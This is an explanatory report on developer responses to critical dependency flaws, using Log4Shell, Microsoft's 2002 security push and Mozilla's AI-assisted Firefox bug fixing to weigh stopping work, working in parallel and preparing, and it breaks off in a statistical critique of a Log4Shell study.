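# How developers respond to critical dependency flaws, and what this implies for patching at frontier AI labs

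## Log4Shell and the path from a fix to a running system

A dependency is software that a program needs to run but that its developers did not write. Most dependencies are libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common jobs such as reading files, encrypting traffic or keeping logs. The project that publishes a library is upstream, and the projects and organisations that use it are downstream. Libraries have dependencies of their own, so most programs contain code that their developers never chose and may not know about.

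When a critical security flaw is found in a popular library, teams whose software depends on it have to replace the flawed version, often within days. They can pause other work to do this or fit it in alongside. Frontier AI labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI face the same choice because they also build on open-source software. Much of the evidence on how developers respond comes from Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021.

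### The flaw and its reach

Log4j keeps a record of what a running program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that looks after several hundred open-source projects. In July 2013 a member of the community opened an issue in the project's public tracker, requesting a way to look up data through JNDI, a standard Java interface that can fetch resources from other machines. The member included code to do it. The maintainers reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents.

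Log4j replaces short expressions, called lookups, with values such as the name of the current user. In the 2025 talk *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, Piotr Karwasz, the chair of the Apache committee responsible for Log4j, explained that the library inserted the text of a log message before evaluating lookups, so it also evaluated any lookup inside the message. This was dangerous because log messages often contain text typed by strangers, such as a username or a search term. An attacker who got a JNDI lookup into a log could make the program load code from the attacker's server and run it. A user had reported this order of evaluation in November 2014, but the maintainers classed it as a feature and added an option to turn it off. In a plain-language account, the Apache Software Foundation adds that a speaker at the 2016 Black Hat security conference recommended against doing what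 Log4j did, but the recommendation never reached the maintainers.

Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), because an attack was simple and required neither special privileges nor any action by the victim. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* classifies scores of 9.0 and above as critical. It is the project's running list of advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw, the affected versions and what users should do.

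Google (2021) measured the reach of the flaw in Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages. By its corrected count, more than 17,000 packages were affected on 19 December, about 4% of the repository, and a quarter of them had a fixed version available. The median advisory affects less than 0.1% of Maven Central packages. Most of the affected packages used Log4j only through another dependency. In an earlier count, which wrongly included a second, harmless Log4j component, the library was more than one level down the dependency chain in over 80% of the packages counted, and as many as nine levels down in some.

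Depth matters because Java developers usually specify an exact version of each dependency, so a new release of Log4j does not automatically reach the packages that depend on it. If package A uses package B and B uses Log4j, A's maintainers will normally wait for B's maintainers to publish a release that specifies the new version. In npm, the equivalent repository for JavaScript, developers more often accept a range of versions, and the next build picks up the newest one in that range. This spreads fixes faster, but Google points out that it can also spread new problems.

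Nobody could warn every Log4j user because nobody had a list of them. The Apache Software Foundation distributes Log4j freely and does not track who installs it. When asked how many systems the flaw affected, the foundation answered in its December 2021 notice, *Apache Log4j CVEs*, that any number would be speculation and probably wrong by a wide margin.

### From private report to public release

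On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw to Apache by private email. He identified the vulnerable code and included a working demonstration. Apache's team discussed it the same day. The next day was Thanksgiving in the United States, and on 26 November the team requested a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws.

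The Log4j team then worked on the fix in public. Developers on most open-source projects propose changes through pull requests, which other developers review before anyone merges them into the code. The Cyber Safety Review Board traced the Log4j fix to two public pull requests, of 29 and 30 November, one of which included the team's discussion. Apache had judged it impractical to keep the matter secret until release because so many parties used the library. The team merged the fix on 5 December and tagged a release candidate, a trial version for a final check, on 6 December, but did not publish an advisory at that point. Apache's rules require a committee vote before any release, and the vote on this one was to last 72 hours.

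On 9 December, before the vote had ended, Chen wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese platform WeChat, where the security company BoundaryX had posted a redacted screenshot of a working exploit. (Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw* dates this email to 8 December, but the Board, which is the better authority, says it arrived at 14:06 UTC on the 9th.) The post also included an analysis of the release candidate, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had found the flaw by reading the fix, though the Board could not confirm this. By Karwasz's count, the patch had then been public for nine days. The team found a problem in the first candidate, prepared a second and cut the vote to seven hours. Version 2.15.0 became generally available on 10 December, and the CVE entry became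 public the same day.

Disclosure, when a flaw becomes public, usually comes with an advisory. Log4Shell was disclosed about a day before users had an upgrade to install. Five days later, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

Three more releases followed before the end of the year, as researchers who now had reason to read the code found more flaws. Published dates for the four releases differ, so the table below compares those in the Apache Software Foundation's *Release notes* with the package index MvnRepository's dates for when a Log4j component reached Maven Central.

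| Release | Release notes | Maven Central | Flaw addressed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 6 December | 10 December | Log4Shell itself (CVE-2021-44228) | 10.0 |
| 2.16.0 | 13 December | 13 December | Incomplete first fix in some non-default configurations (CVE-2021-45046) | 9.0, at first 3.7 |
| 2.17.0 | 17 December | 18 December | Endless recursion that can crash a program (CVE-2021-45105) | 5.9 |
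| 2.17.1 | 27 December | 27 December | Code execution by an attacker who can edit the logging configuration (CVE-2021-44832) | 6.6 |

Only the first row has a gap that matters. The notes for 2.15.0 give the release candidate's date, but ordinary users could not get the finished version until 10 December. Some accounts date the later releases to 14, 18 and 28 December, which are the dates of the matching CVE entries. The Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2022) also gives 28 December for 2.17.1.

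The urgency of upgrading to version 2.16.0 was the hardest to judge. Version 2.15.0, the first fix, had turned off lookups in log messages by default and restricted JNDI. Version 2.16.0 removed message lookups altogether and turned JNDI off unless a user enabled it. Apache's notes recommended 2.16.0 but described it as extra hardening that the original flaw did not require, and the additional flaw it fixed had a score of only 3.7. Researchers then showed that attackers could still run code remotely on some systems with 2.15.0, and Apache raised the score to 9.0. A team that read the first rating and put the upgrade off until January had made a defensible decision, but the information behind it soon went out of date. Teams that relied on a workaround had the same problem. Apache had at first offered users who could not upgrade a setting that disabled message lookups, but later listed that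 setting among its discredited measures.

How fast a project patched therefore depends on which release counts as the fix. The last of these releases came seventeen days after the first usable one, and a project that adopted 2.15.0 immediately still had three upgrades to make. The same ambiguity affects figures such as the one in a study of 53 open-source projects, which was about six days.

### The maintainers

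Most of the people who wrote the fixes were volunteers with other jobs. Gary Gregory, who had worked on Log4j for nearly a decade, was a full-time software engineer at another company. Christian Grobmeier, a longtime team member, told Bloomberg that his colleagues had families and other obligations but "put everything aside" and worked through the weekend after disclosure. About a month later, he said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that some of them had missed a lot of sleep, and that several of the later fixes were unrelated to Log4Shell and came about because many more people had suddenly started reading the code. He gave a darker account in GitHub's 2025 *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, recalling that some of the team felt they had to fix the library within days or close the project, and that each fix seemed to expose another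 flaw.

The team that maintained Log4j did set other things aside, but the ones Grobmeier describes are family life and rest. It is harder to tell whether the team also set aside other work on Log4j. Nearly every member of the logging committee helped with the flaws. The Apache Software Foundation minutes record 1,398 commits (saved changes to the code) across its logging projects in the quarter, an increase of 366%, and 828 emails on the developers' list, up from 172 the quarter before. But the commit count includes all changes, not just security fixes, and an emergency makes a project look busy whether or not its ordinary work has stopped. The same problem affects any attempt to infer developers' priorities from raw activity counts.

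### From upstream fix to running system

For everyone else, the work began once the fix was finished. The remediation window is the time from disclosure until a given system is running the fixed version, and it includes several steps controlled by different people.

| Step | Who controls it | What a public repository shows |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix | The library's maintainers | The change, if they work in the open |
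| Upstream release | The library's maintainers | Version and date |
| Downstream awareness | Each downstream team | Little, unless someone opens an issue |
| Pull request | A downstream developer or an automated tool | Everything, if the project is open source |
| Review | The downstream project's reviewers | Comments and approvals, if the project is open source |
| Merge | The downstream project's maintainers | Date and author, if the project is open source |
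| Downstream release | The downstream project's maintainers | Version and date, if they publish it |
| Deployment | Whoever runs the software | Usually nothing |
| Check | Whoever runs the software | Usually nothing |

Some of these steps can go quickly. Apache sent notifications, including machine-readable data, within half an hour of the fix, although many of the people the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed first heard of the flaw on Twitter. Tools such as Dependabot can open the pull request without waiting for a developer to notice the new version. Debian, a Linux distribution, had packaged 2.15.0 by 11 December, one day after its general release. Other projects went through the steps more than once in a week. Amazon released a library with Log4j 2.16.0 on 15 December and updated it to 2.17.0 on 19 December, according to MvnRepository.

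The last two steps are the slowest to complete and the hardest to observe. An organisation that bought a product containing Log4j had to wait for the vendor to update it. In the meantime, security teams blocked suspicious traffic, deleted the vulnerable part of the library by hand or disconnected machines from the network. Once an upgrade was available, organisations still had to judge how quickly to deploy it, because a hurried change can break a working system. The Board also found that the response delayed other important work. Checking was difficult too, because common scanning methods often missed copies of Log4j inside other components.

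Downloads give a rough idea of how long vulnerable versions stay in use. Karwasz reports that half of users had downloaded a patched version within 30 days, and that three years later a fifth were still downloading a vulnerable one. A download is weak evidence of what is running, since a team may download a new version and deploy it much later or never. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

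A frontier lab is mainly at the downstream end of this path. Its engineers build and train models with a training framework, such as PyTorch, and run the trained models with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang. A serving library passes users' requests to the engine and returns its answers. All of this software has dependencies, so a flaw can enter a lab's systems through a package that none of its engineers selected, much as Log4j entered thousands of Java programs. When the affected project is open source, outsiders can usually see the upstream fix and its release date. The lab's own pull request, review, merge, deployment and check normally take place in private systems, so outsiders can see them only if the lab publishes an account.

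## Three views of how developers should respond

Developers usually have other work under way when they learn of a critical flaw in a dependency, and their advisers disagree about what to do with that work. The most familiar advice is to stop it. In *Drop it All or Pick it Up?*, a study of how 53 open-source projects responded to Log4Shell, Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula (2024) call this the common assumption, but argue that helping developers with their pending work is just as important. Government security agencies tend to emphasize what a team has prepared before the flaw appears.

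### Stopping other work

The case for stopping other work is that a system stays exposed until it is patched. Once a flaw is public, attackers can read about it too, and the Cyber Safety Review Board described the result as a race between upgrades and attacks. If attackers have a 1% chance of breaking into a vulnerable system each day, the risk is nearly 6% over six days but about 2% over two. Shipping a feature a week late usually does a company little harm, whereas it can't take back stolen data. On this reasoning, a team should keep assigning people to the fix as long as each extra person gets the system patched sooner.

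Mozilla, which develops Firefox, recently stated this view forcefully after a surge of security bugs in early 2026. In February, Mozilla and Anthropic used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the scan produced 112 reports, 22 of which were security-sensitive bugs. Fourteen of those were high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla assigned several engineering teams to check the findings and write patches, and shipped the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February. "We did mobilize as sort of an incident response," the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

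Mozilla then received early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with it. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that one such bug would have been a red alert in 2025, and that so many at once made the team wonder whether it could keep up. He told other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else" and give the task "relentless and single-minded focus". According to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Holley told WIRED that engineering leaders at very large firms planned to pull thousands of engineers "off of everything" for six months.

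The volume of work helps explain the advice. Mozilla typically shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. It shipped 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. The engineers describe long days over several months.

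These flaws were in Mozilla's own code, and a flaw in a dependency requires a different response. Mozilla had hundreds of separate bugs and could divide them among its engineers. A team that used Log4j had to make the same upgrade wherever the library appeared, and could not make it until Apache had published a fixed version. Mozilla also knew of no attackers using its bugs. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rated none critical, a label it keeps for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. The argument from exposure is therefore stronger after a disclosure like Log4Shell than it was for Mozilla, but there is less reason to put a hundred people on the problem.

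Holley did not recommend stopping work for every security improvement. In the same post, he wrote that Mozilla could not "stop everything" to rewrite decades of C++ code in Rust, a language that prevents some common kinds of flaw. Neither of Mozilla's two posts lists the projects it put off, so outsiders cannot tell how fully it reprioritised.

Microsoft's Windows security push of 2002 is an earlier stand-down with a fuller public account. On 15 January 2002 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told all staff in a memo that security was now a priority, but planning had already begun. In *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, told Stevenson that a team of between one and two thousand people had stopped feature work in late 2001 to secure the Common Language Runtime, the software that runs .NET programs. Microsoft adapted the method for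 the much larger Windows team. Lipner's group drew up a schedule in December and spent January preparing training materials and a database in which an individual developer would sign off on each file in Windows. In the last week of January about four trainers taught 8,500 people to write secure code. From 1 February, Lipner said, "everyone stopped and focused entirely on security".

The Windows team began with threat models, which analyze how someone might attack each part of a product and how much damage would follow, and used them to decide what to examine first. Developers then reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. They gave sample code top priority because outside programmers would copy it into their own applications. By the end of March the team had made some design changes and knew what else it had to do.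 The stand-down was therefore mostly a search for flaws, and developers did much of the repair work after they returned to the normal development cycle.

The security push also took longer and cost more than planned. Gates wrote in an email that he had expected it to last 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (quoted in Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*, Reuters). Other accounts put its length at two months (Howard and Lipner, 2003, *Inside the Windows security push*), more than two months (Microsoft, 2003), or 10 to 12 weeks (Thurrott, 2002, *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*). Microsoft delayed its .Net Server products and a trial version of its SQL Server database (eWeek, *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*). Other product teams, including Office and Exchange, held their own stand-downs of one to two months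 between March and July.

A team that stops all other work can delay other security fixes. Thurrott reports that Microsoft also halted work on service packs for Windows XP and Windows 2000, which were bundles of updates for existing users. Many of the changes from the push went into the XP service pack, so XP users got a safer update but waited longer for it.

Unlike Mozilla and Microsoft, Google was responding to a single flaw in someone else's library in December 2021. It had more than 500 engineers working on Log4j, according to Newser's *Tech Teams Rush to Plug Software Hole Before Attacks* (2021), a summary of a Washington Post report. The summary does not cover what else those engineers were doing that week. Still, the figure makes sense for a company of that size, because even if each upgrade is simple, a large company may have thousands of programs to search and can divide the search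 among many people.

### Carrying on in parallel

The work in a single project is often too small to divide. In the study by Maeprasart and colleagues, the median pull request about Log4Shell changed one file, adding one line and deleting one. Other pull requests in the same projects had medians of two files, eight added lines and three deleted lines. Such a fix typically changes the version number in the file where a project lists its dependencies. One developer can do this and another can review it, but a third has little to contribute. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for an upstream release, for automated tests to finish or for a safe moment to deploy, and pausing work on an unrelated feature does not shorten those waits.

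Even a small change can break a working system if a team rushes it. In 2002, Microsoft's customers asked the company to release patches immediately but also to test them thoroughly first. Microsoft chose thorough testing over speed. Its chief security strategist, Scott Charney, explained that "a poorly designed patch provides no security at all". Testing takes people who know the system well, so developers from an unrelated project may be of little use.

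Maeprasart and colleagues go further and argue that pending work can affect how quickly a team fixes even a single flaw and how much effort the fix takes. They give no example, but a project might have published its last release three months ago and since merged half of a redesign. To publish a version with the new Log4j, its maintainers must either finish the redesign, take it out, or go back to the last release and apply the fix there. In another project, the new library might need a later version of Java, and the pull request for that upgrade might be waiting for review. In both cases, some of the pending work is part of the fix, and a manager who ordered the team to drop it would slow the fix down. The argument is weaker for projects that can easily patch their last release, because they can leave unfinished work where it is.

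The three researchers support this with the activity they measured after disclosure and a social media post about the Log4j maintainers. The post describes the maintainers working without sleep on fixes, documentation and replies to questions, while strangers attacked them for a feature the maintainers themselves disliked. Maeprasart and colleagues read it as a sign that the team would have welcomed help. That seems right, but the flaw itself had created all the tasks in the post, so the post is a good argument for helping overloaded maintainers but gives little support for clearing a backlog of unrelated requests. The researchers also propose a tool that would show developers which pending issues and pull requests might affect a library, but they leave open whether developers would want it.

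Two of the three, Ali Ouni and Raula Gaikovina Kula, also worked on a study that gives the opposite advice. *Characterising Contributions that Coincide with Vulnerability Mitigation in NPM Libraries* (Rojpaisarnkit, Damrongsiri and colleagues, 2024) examined JavaScript libraries with known flaws and found that developers kept fixing unrelated bugs and adding features while the flaws remained open. It concluded that these developers should have put the flaws first, because in practice a vulnerability "should be fixed as fast as possible".

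Two overlapping teams saw developers doing other work during a security problem. One took it as a reason to help with that work, and the other as a failure to set priorities. The different settings may explain part of the disagreement. The npm researchers matched security advisories to the libraries they affected, so they mostly studied upstream maintainers, whose delays hold up everyone who uses the library. The Log4Shell researchers studied projects that depended on Log4j, where a delay affects only that project and its users. One could consistently advise upstream maintainers to stop other work and downstream teams to continue it. But neither team compared developers who stopped other work with those who didn't, so both recommendations go beyond the data.

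Security is also a reason to carry on with other work, which can include fixes for other flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the Log4j response had delayed some of these fixes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* tells organisations to rank flaws by risk, since not all of them need immediate action. A team that does this may find that the flaw in the headlines is less dangerous to it than one already in its queue, for example if the team uses the affected library only in a tool that never handles input from outsiders.

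### Preparing beforehand

The Cyber Safety Review Board argued in detail for preparation. After taking evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, it concluded that the organisations that had responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and established processes to judge the risk and mobilise. Few organisations could do this at the speed the flaw required.

A team has to find every copy of a library before it can finish upgrading it, and it should not deploy the upgrade until it knows that nothing important will break. Someone with authority also has to decide whether to accept an interruption to the service. A good inventory shortens the search, automated tests shorten the checking, and people who have rehearsed a plan know who makes the decision. Without this preparation, a team may still spend the first few days looking for the library, even if it cancels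 all its other work.

Israel's National Cyber Directorate told the Board that it had combined vulnerability scan results with a database of systems and their configurations, and with data from internet providers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told the Board that it had used a scoring method introduced after serious flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server earlier in 2021. The Israeli officials also credited having the right people in place, with staff dedicated to critical infrastructure. Their account supports both preparing in advance and mounting a large response on the day.

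This evidence is limited because the Board relied on voluntary interviews and written answers, and it did not publish response times for prepared and unprepared organisations. Organisations with good inventories probably also have larger budgets and more security staff, which would help them anyway. One widely recommended form of preparation is a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. In theory, a company can search its lists for Log4j and find every affected product. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used such lists, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them. The lists described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers and were hard to process automatically. An inventory is only useful in an emergency if somebody has already checked that a team can use it to find the affected products.

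Google's experience shows more clearly how building tools in advance can reduce the number of people needed to patch a flaw. Its developers have a tool for making the same change across the company's entire codebase, and they often use it for security fixes. No equivalent existed for open-source projects outside Google, so in an effort called Operation Rosehub, the company recruited engineers from across its teams to patch them by hand. They eventually fixed 2,600 projects, according to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*. Sourcegraph sells software for making large-scale changes, so it has a reason to tell this story. But the comparison is useful because both cases come from the same company, which needed many more people where it had no tool.

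Mozilla's engineers also partly credit preparation for what they did in 2026. After the February scan, they built a pipeline in which an AI model looked for bugs and wrote a test to demonstrate each one. It ran on top of their existing system for fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program unusual input to make it crash. They connected the pipeline to Mozilla's normal process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes. When Mythos Preview became available, the engineers could swap it in for the earlier model and, in their words, "hit the ground running". Older work also helped. Researchers had found several ways out of the sandbox that isolates websites from the rest of the browser, and Mozilla had responded with a design change that blocked the whole approach. Mozilla later found in its logs that this change had defeated many attempts by the AI models to use the same approach.

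Mozilla both prepared and reprioritised, so we can't tell from its experience which mattered more. The same is true of Microsoft, which spent about two months planning its stand-down. Microsoft did not rehearse at anything near the scale of Windows, which may be why Gates's estimate was so inaccurate.

The argument for preparation has become more pressing as AI systems find more flaws. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urges all organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Companies have often put features ahead of long-term maintenance, and the NCSC expects AI to expose the weaknesses that have built up over decades as a result, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'*. A team can set aside its other work for one critical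 flaw a year, but if there is one every week, it will never get back to that work, which includes preparing for the next flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board similarly wrote in 2022 that security staff could not keep spending most of their resources on new emergencies.

Finding flaws faster is also of little use to an organisation that cannot deal with them. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC says that AI bug-finding works only if an organisation has the processes and people to check, rank and fix what it finds. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

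Even a prepared team needs some of its engineers to put the flaw ahead of their other work. Preparation may reduce how many people have to stop that work and for how long, and part of preparing is deciding in advance who they will be. The organisations that the Board praised could also mobilise their whole staff.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

These views rest partly on different beliefs about what happens after a disclosure. It is unclear whether teams continue their other work. A busy repository does not settle this, as with the surge in Log4j's own commits, and automated tools account for some of the activity. If most teams already stop other work, advising them to stop will change little, and the behaviour of the few that carried on becomes more interesting.

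Even if other work continues, it may not delay the fix. It probably does when the same few people write features, review changes and handle security, but probably not when a team is waiting for an upstream release. These cases cannot be distinguished from activity counts alone. A project that closes ten feature requests before it upgrades might have upgraded sooner without them, or its developers might have had nothing else to do while they waited.

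It is also unclear how closely frontier AI labs resemble the projects in these studies. Maeprasart and colleagues drew their sample from Java libraries with a median of 17 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and a median of zero other packages depending on them. A lab has paid engineers and many more systems to search, so it can probably make better use of extra people than a small project can. It also runs customer-facing services and training jobs that may last for weeks. For these, the slow step may be finding a safe time to restart, however many engineers are available.

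## Whether other work rose or fell after Log4Shell

The main evidence on whether developers set other work aside for Log4Shell comes from Maeprasart and colleagues, who found that later pull requests closed sooner than earlier ones, at least among those they analysed. They concluded that developers became more active after disclosure and resolved their pending pull requests and issues before attending to the fix. The data do not fully support this conclusion, because the number of unrelated pull requests per day did not clearly rise and the researchers do not report the order in which developers did their work.

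### The sample

The researchers searched Libraries.io, an index of open-source packages, and found 367 Maven projects that depended on log4j-core, the part of Log4j with the flaw. Of these, 227 kept their code on GitHub. Between 1 and 27 December 2021, 89 of the GitHub projects had at least one pull request and 71 had at least one issue. The researchers searched titles and descriptions for "log4j" and treated the matches, 219 pull requests and 354 issues from 53 projects, as responses to Log4Shell. These made up about 12% of the 1,827 pull requests and 13% of the 2,631 issues in the whole collection.

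The median project had 17 GitHub stars, but the mean was 1,176 and the highest count was 46,234. A few busy projects could have supplied a large share of the pull requests, and the researchers pooled them without reporting results by project. It is also unclear whether the 1,827 pull requests came from all 89 projects or only from the 53 that mentioned Log4j. If they came from all 89, some of the "other work" took place in projects that never visibly responded to the flaw, and that work would reveal little about how developers divided their time.

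The response times come from only those 53 projects. Some of the other 174 on GitHub may have had no active maintainers, and some may have patched later or not at all. Others may have patched without a pull request. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted the fixed version of a vulnerable library, and found no linked pull request or issue for 41.7% of them.

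### How fast the fixes came

Maeprasart and colleagues counted from 10 December, the day the advisory came out. The table gives their figures in days.

| Interval | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to pull request | 4.88 | 5.31 | 14.17 |
| Pull request to closing | 0.50 | 1.30 | 6.46 |
| Disclosure to closing | 5.97 | 6.35 | 13.91 |

Most of the delay came before anyone opened a pull request. Once one existed, half closed within 12 hours.

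The rows cannot all describe the same pull requests. If they did, the longest total would be at least as long as the longest wait for a pull request, and the third mean would be 6.61, the sum of the first two (5.31 and 1.30). Most likely, the team could calculate a total only for pull requests that had closed, and left the rest out of the last two rows.

The six-day figure is also a median across pull requests, not projects. The 53 projects had about four Log4Shell pull requests each on average, and many of these were probably repeat upgrades, because Log4j published several fixes that month. Repeat upgrades can make a quick project look slow. If a project moved to version 2.15.0 on the day of disclosure, to 2.16.0 four days later and to 2.17.0 four days after that, its median response time would be four days, although it had responded at once. The short observation period has the opposite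 effect, because it leaves out late responses. The data end on 27 December, so a project that opened its first pull request on 1 January, 22 days after disclosure, would not raise the median.

Wen and Peng (2026), in *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software*, found a similar average patch time of about 5.83 days. They had collected 28 open-source projects to test a scanner, and the average leaves out four that used the older Log4j 1.x. Elasticsearch and Apache SkyWalking released patches within a day or two, while Apache Tapestry took 11 days and the Arduino IDE took 12. The projects were mostly large, many belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, and one was Log4j itself. Wen and Peng chose them because they had a documented history of Log4j flaws, so the list is unlikely to include a project that nobody patched. They also used release dates, and a release usually comes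 some time after a pull request is merged. Both studies found that active projects responded within about a week, but they measured different intervals.

Over a longer period the response looks slower. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki, Kula and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,650 Java packages that depended on Log4j and timed their move to version 2.17.0 or later. Of the 2,210 updates it found, 72.67% came within three months of that version's release and 95.07% within a year. These percentages leave out packages that never updated. The 72.67% comes to about 1,600 updates, or 15% of the 10,650 packages. That understates the share of exposed packages that updated within three months, because some of the 10,650 may have been abandoned before the flaw or may first have used Log4j in a safe version. The true share lies between 15% and 73%.

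Even so, the response to Log4Shell was unusually fast. Hasan and colleagues followed 832 flaws in Java libraries. Among the projects they saw adopt a fix after a flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, the median delay was 88 days. In one of the two most common sequences of events, a developer or bot opened a pull request or issue a median of 105 days after disclosure, and the project adopted the fixed version a median of 0 days later. In the other, the medians were 57.5 and 6 days. Most of the delay therefore came before the pull request, as it did with Log4Shell, but it lasted months instead of days.

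Hasan and colleagues also read a sample of 171 of these pull requests and issues. Only 7% mentioned the flaw, and the rest were routine updates that happened to include the fix. Most of these teams never had to choose between the fix and their other work, because the fix came with that work. Log4Shell is useful for studying this choice because hundreds of pull requests named the library within three weeks, but that response also makes it a poor guide to ordinary flaws.

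### What developers discussed

Maeprasart and colleagues also classified 208 comments about Log4Shell by the writer's purpose. Three of the researchers classified the first 30 together. One then classified the rest, another checked that work, and the third settled disagreements. They do not report how often they disagreed.

| Purpose of the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Giving information | 61 |
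| Seeking information | 43 |
| Proposing a solution | 38 |
| Little meaning, such as thanks | 37 |
| Giving an opinion on some aspect | 24 |
| Reporting a problem | 5 |

In one comment, a developer told colleagues that the follow-up flaw's severity score had risen to 9.0. In another, someone asked when a fixed version would be available on Maven. The researchers report in their summary that 61.2% of comments gave or sought information, but 104 of 208 comments is 50%. Leaving out the 37 comments with little meaning gives 60.8%, so they may have used a smaller total for that figure.

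This fits what Stack Overflow (2022), a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported: developers came looking for answers after the disclosure, and questions about security had also gone up after earlier major flaws and breaches. Pull request counts do not capture the time it takes to answer such questions. A maintainer who spends an afternoon telling users whether they are affected may open no pull requests and so appear inactive in the data.

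### Lifespans before and after disclosure

The claim that developers became more active is based on how long pull requests stayed open. The researchers compared 500 pull requests from before disclosure with 948 from after it, 166 of which concerned Log4Shell. They used two related statistics, the Mann-Whitney U test and Cliff's delta.

The Mann-Whitney test compares two groups by rank instead of by average. It suits pull request lifespans because a few pull requests stay open for a very long time and would distort an average. For example, suppose three pull requests from before disclosure took 2, 5 and 9 days to close, and three from afterwards took 1, 3 and 4. Pairing each earlier one with each later one gives nine pairs, and the earlier one took longer in seven of them. That count is the test's statistic, U. If the date made no difference, U would be around 4.5, half the number of pairs.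 The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed.

A low p-value does not mean that the difference is large. The study's two groups form 474,000 pairs, and with that many even a slight tendency can produce a low p-value. Cliff's delta measures the size of the tendency:

δ = (pairs in which the earlier one took longer − pairs in which the later one took longer) ÷ all pairs

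In the example, this is (7 − 2) ÷ 9, or 0.56. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and zero means neither group tends to take longer. Maeprasart and colleagues call an absolute value below 0.147 negligible, one from 0.147 to 0.33 small, one up to 0.474 medium, and anything above that large.

The study found that pull requests from after disclosure closed sooner, with a p-value below 0.01 and a large delta. It does not give the exact delta, but a value of 0.474 would mean that, ignoring ties, the earlier pull request stayed open longer than the later one in about 74% of pairs. The p-value probably overstates the certainty because the test treats every pull request as independent. Pull requests from one project share the same reviewers and habits, so a change in one very busy project could shift the overall result.

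The 166 Log4Shell pull requests stayed open longer than the 1,282 others, again with a large delta. This surprised the researchers, who had expected developers to hurry the security fix through. The fixes were also much smaller than the other changes, so they should have been quicker to review. Developers asked for reviewers about equally often in both groups. Half of the Log4Shell pull requests closed within half a day, so most of the others must have closed very quickly. Many of these other pull requests were probably automatic updates, or changes that developers merged without waiting for a colleague.

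None of this measures how much work developers did. A team that opens ten pull requests and closes each in two days has done less than a team that opens fifty and closes each in four, even though its pull requests have shorter lifespans. Closing a pull request can also mean rejecting it. Dependabot closes its own pull requests when a newer version of the library replaces the one it had suggested, which would have happened repeatedly as successive Log4j fixes came out.

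Shorter lifespans also do not show that developers cleared their pending work before the fix. Pull requests pending on 10 December belong to the earlier group, which had the longer lifespans. If developers had abandoned those pull requests to work on Log4j, the requests would have stayed open longer, and later ones would have looked fast by comparison. To tell whether a team sped up or dropped its other work, one would need to know, for each project, which pending pull requests closed before the fix and which closed after it. The researchers do not report this, or how long issues stayed open, although their conclusion covers issues too.

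### Pull requests per day

The number of new pull requests per day measures activity more directly. Maeprasart and colleagues do not give it, so the rates below are this report's own calculations from their totals. The 500 earlier pull requests cover nine days, from 1 to 9 December, and none concerned Log4Shell. The 948 later ones cover 18 days, and 782 of them concerned other work.

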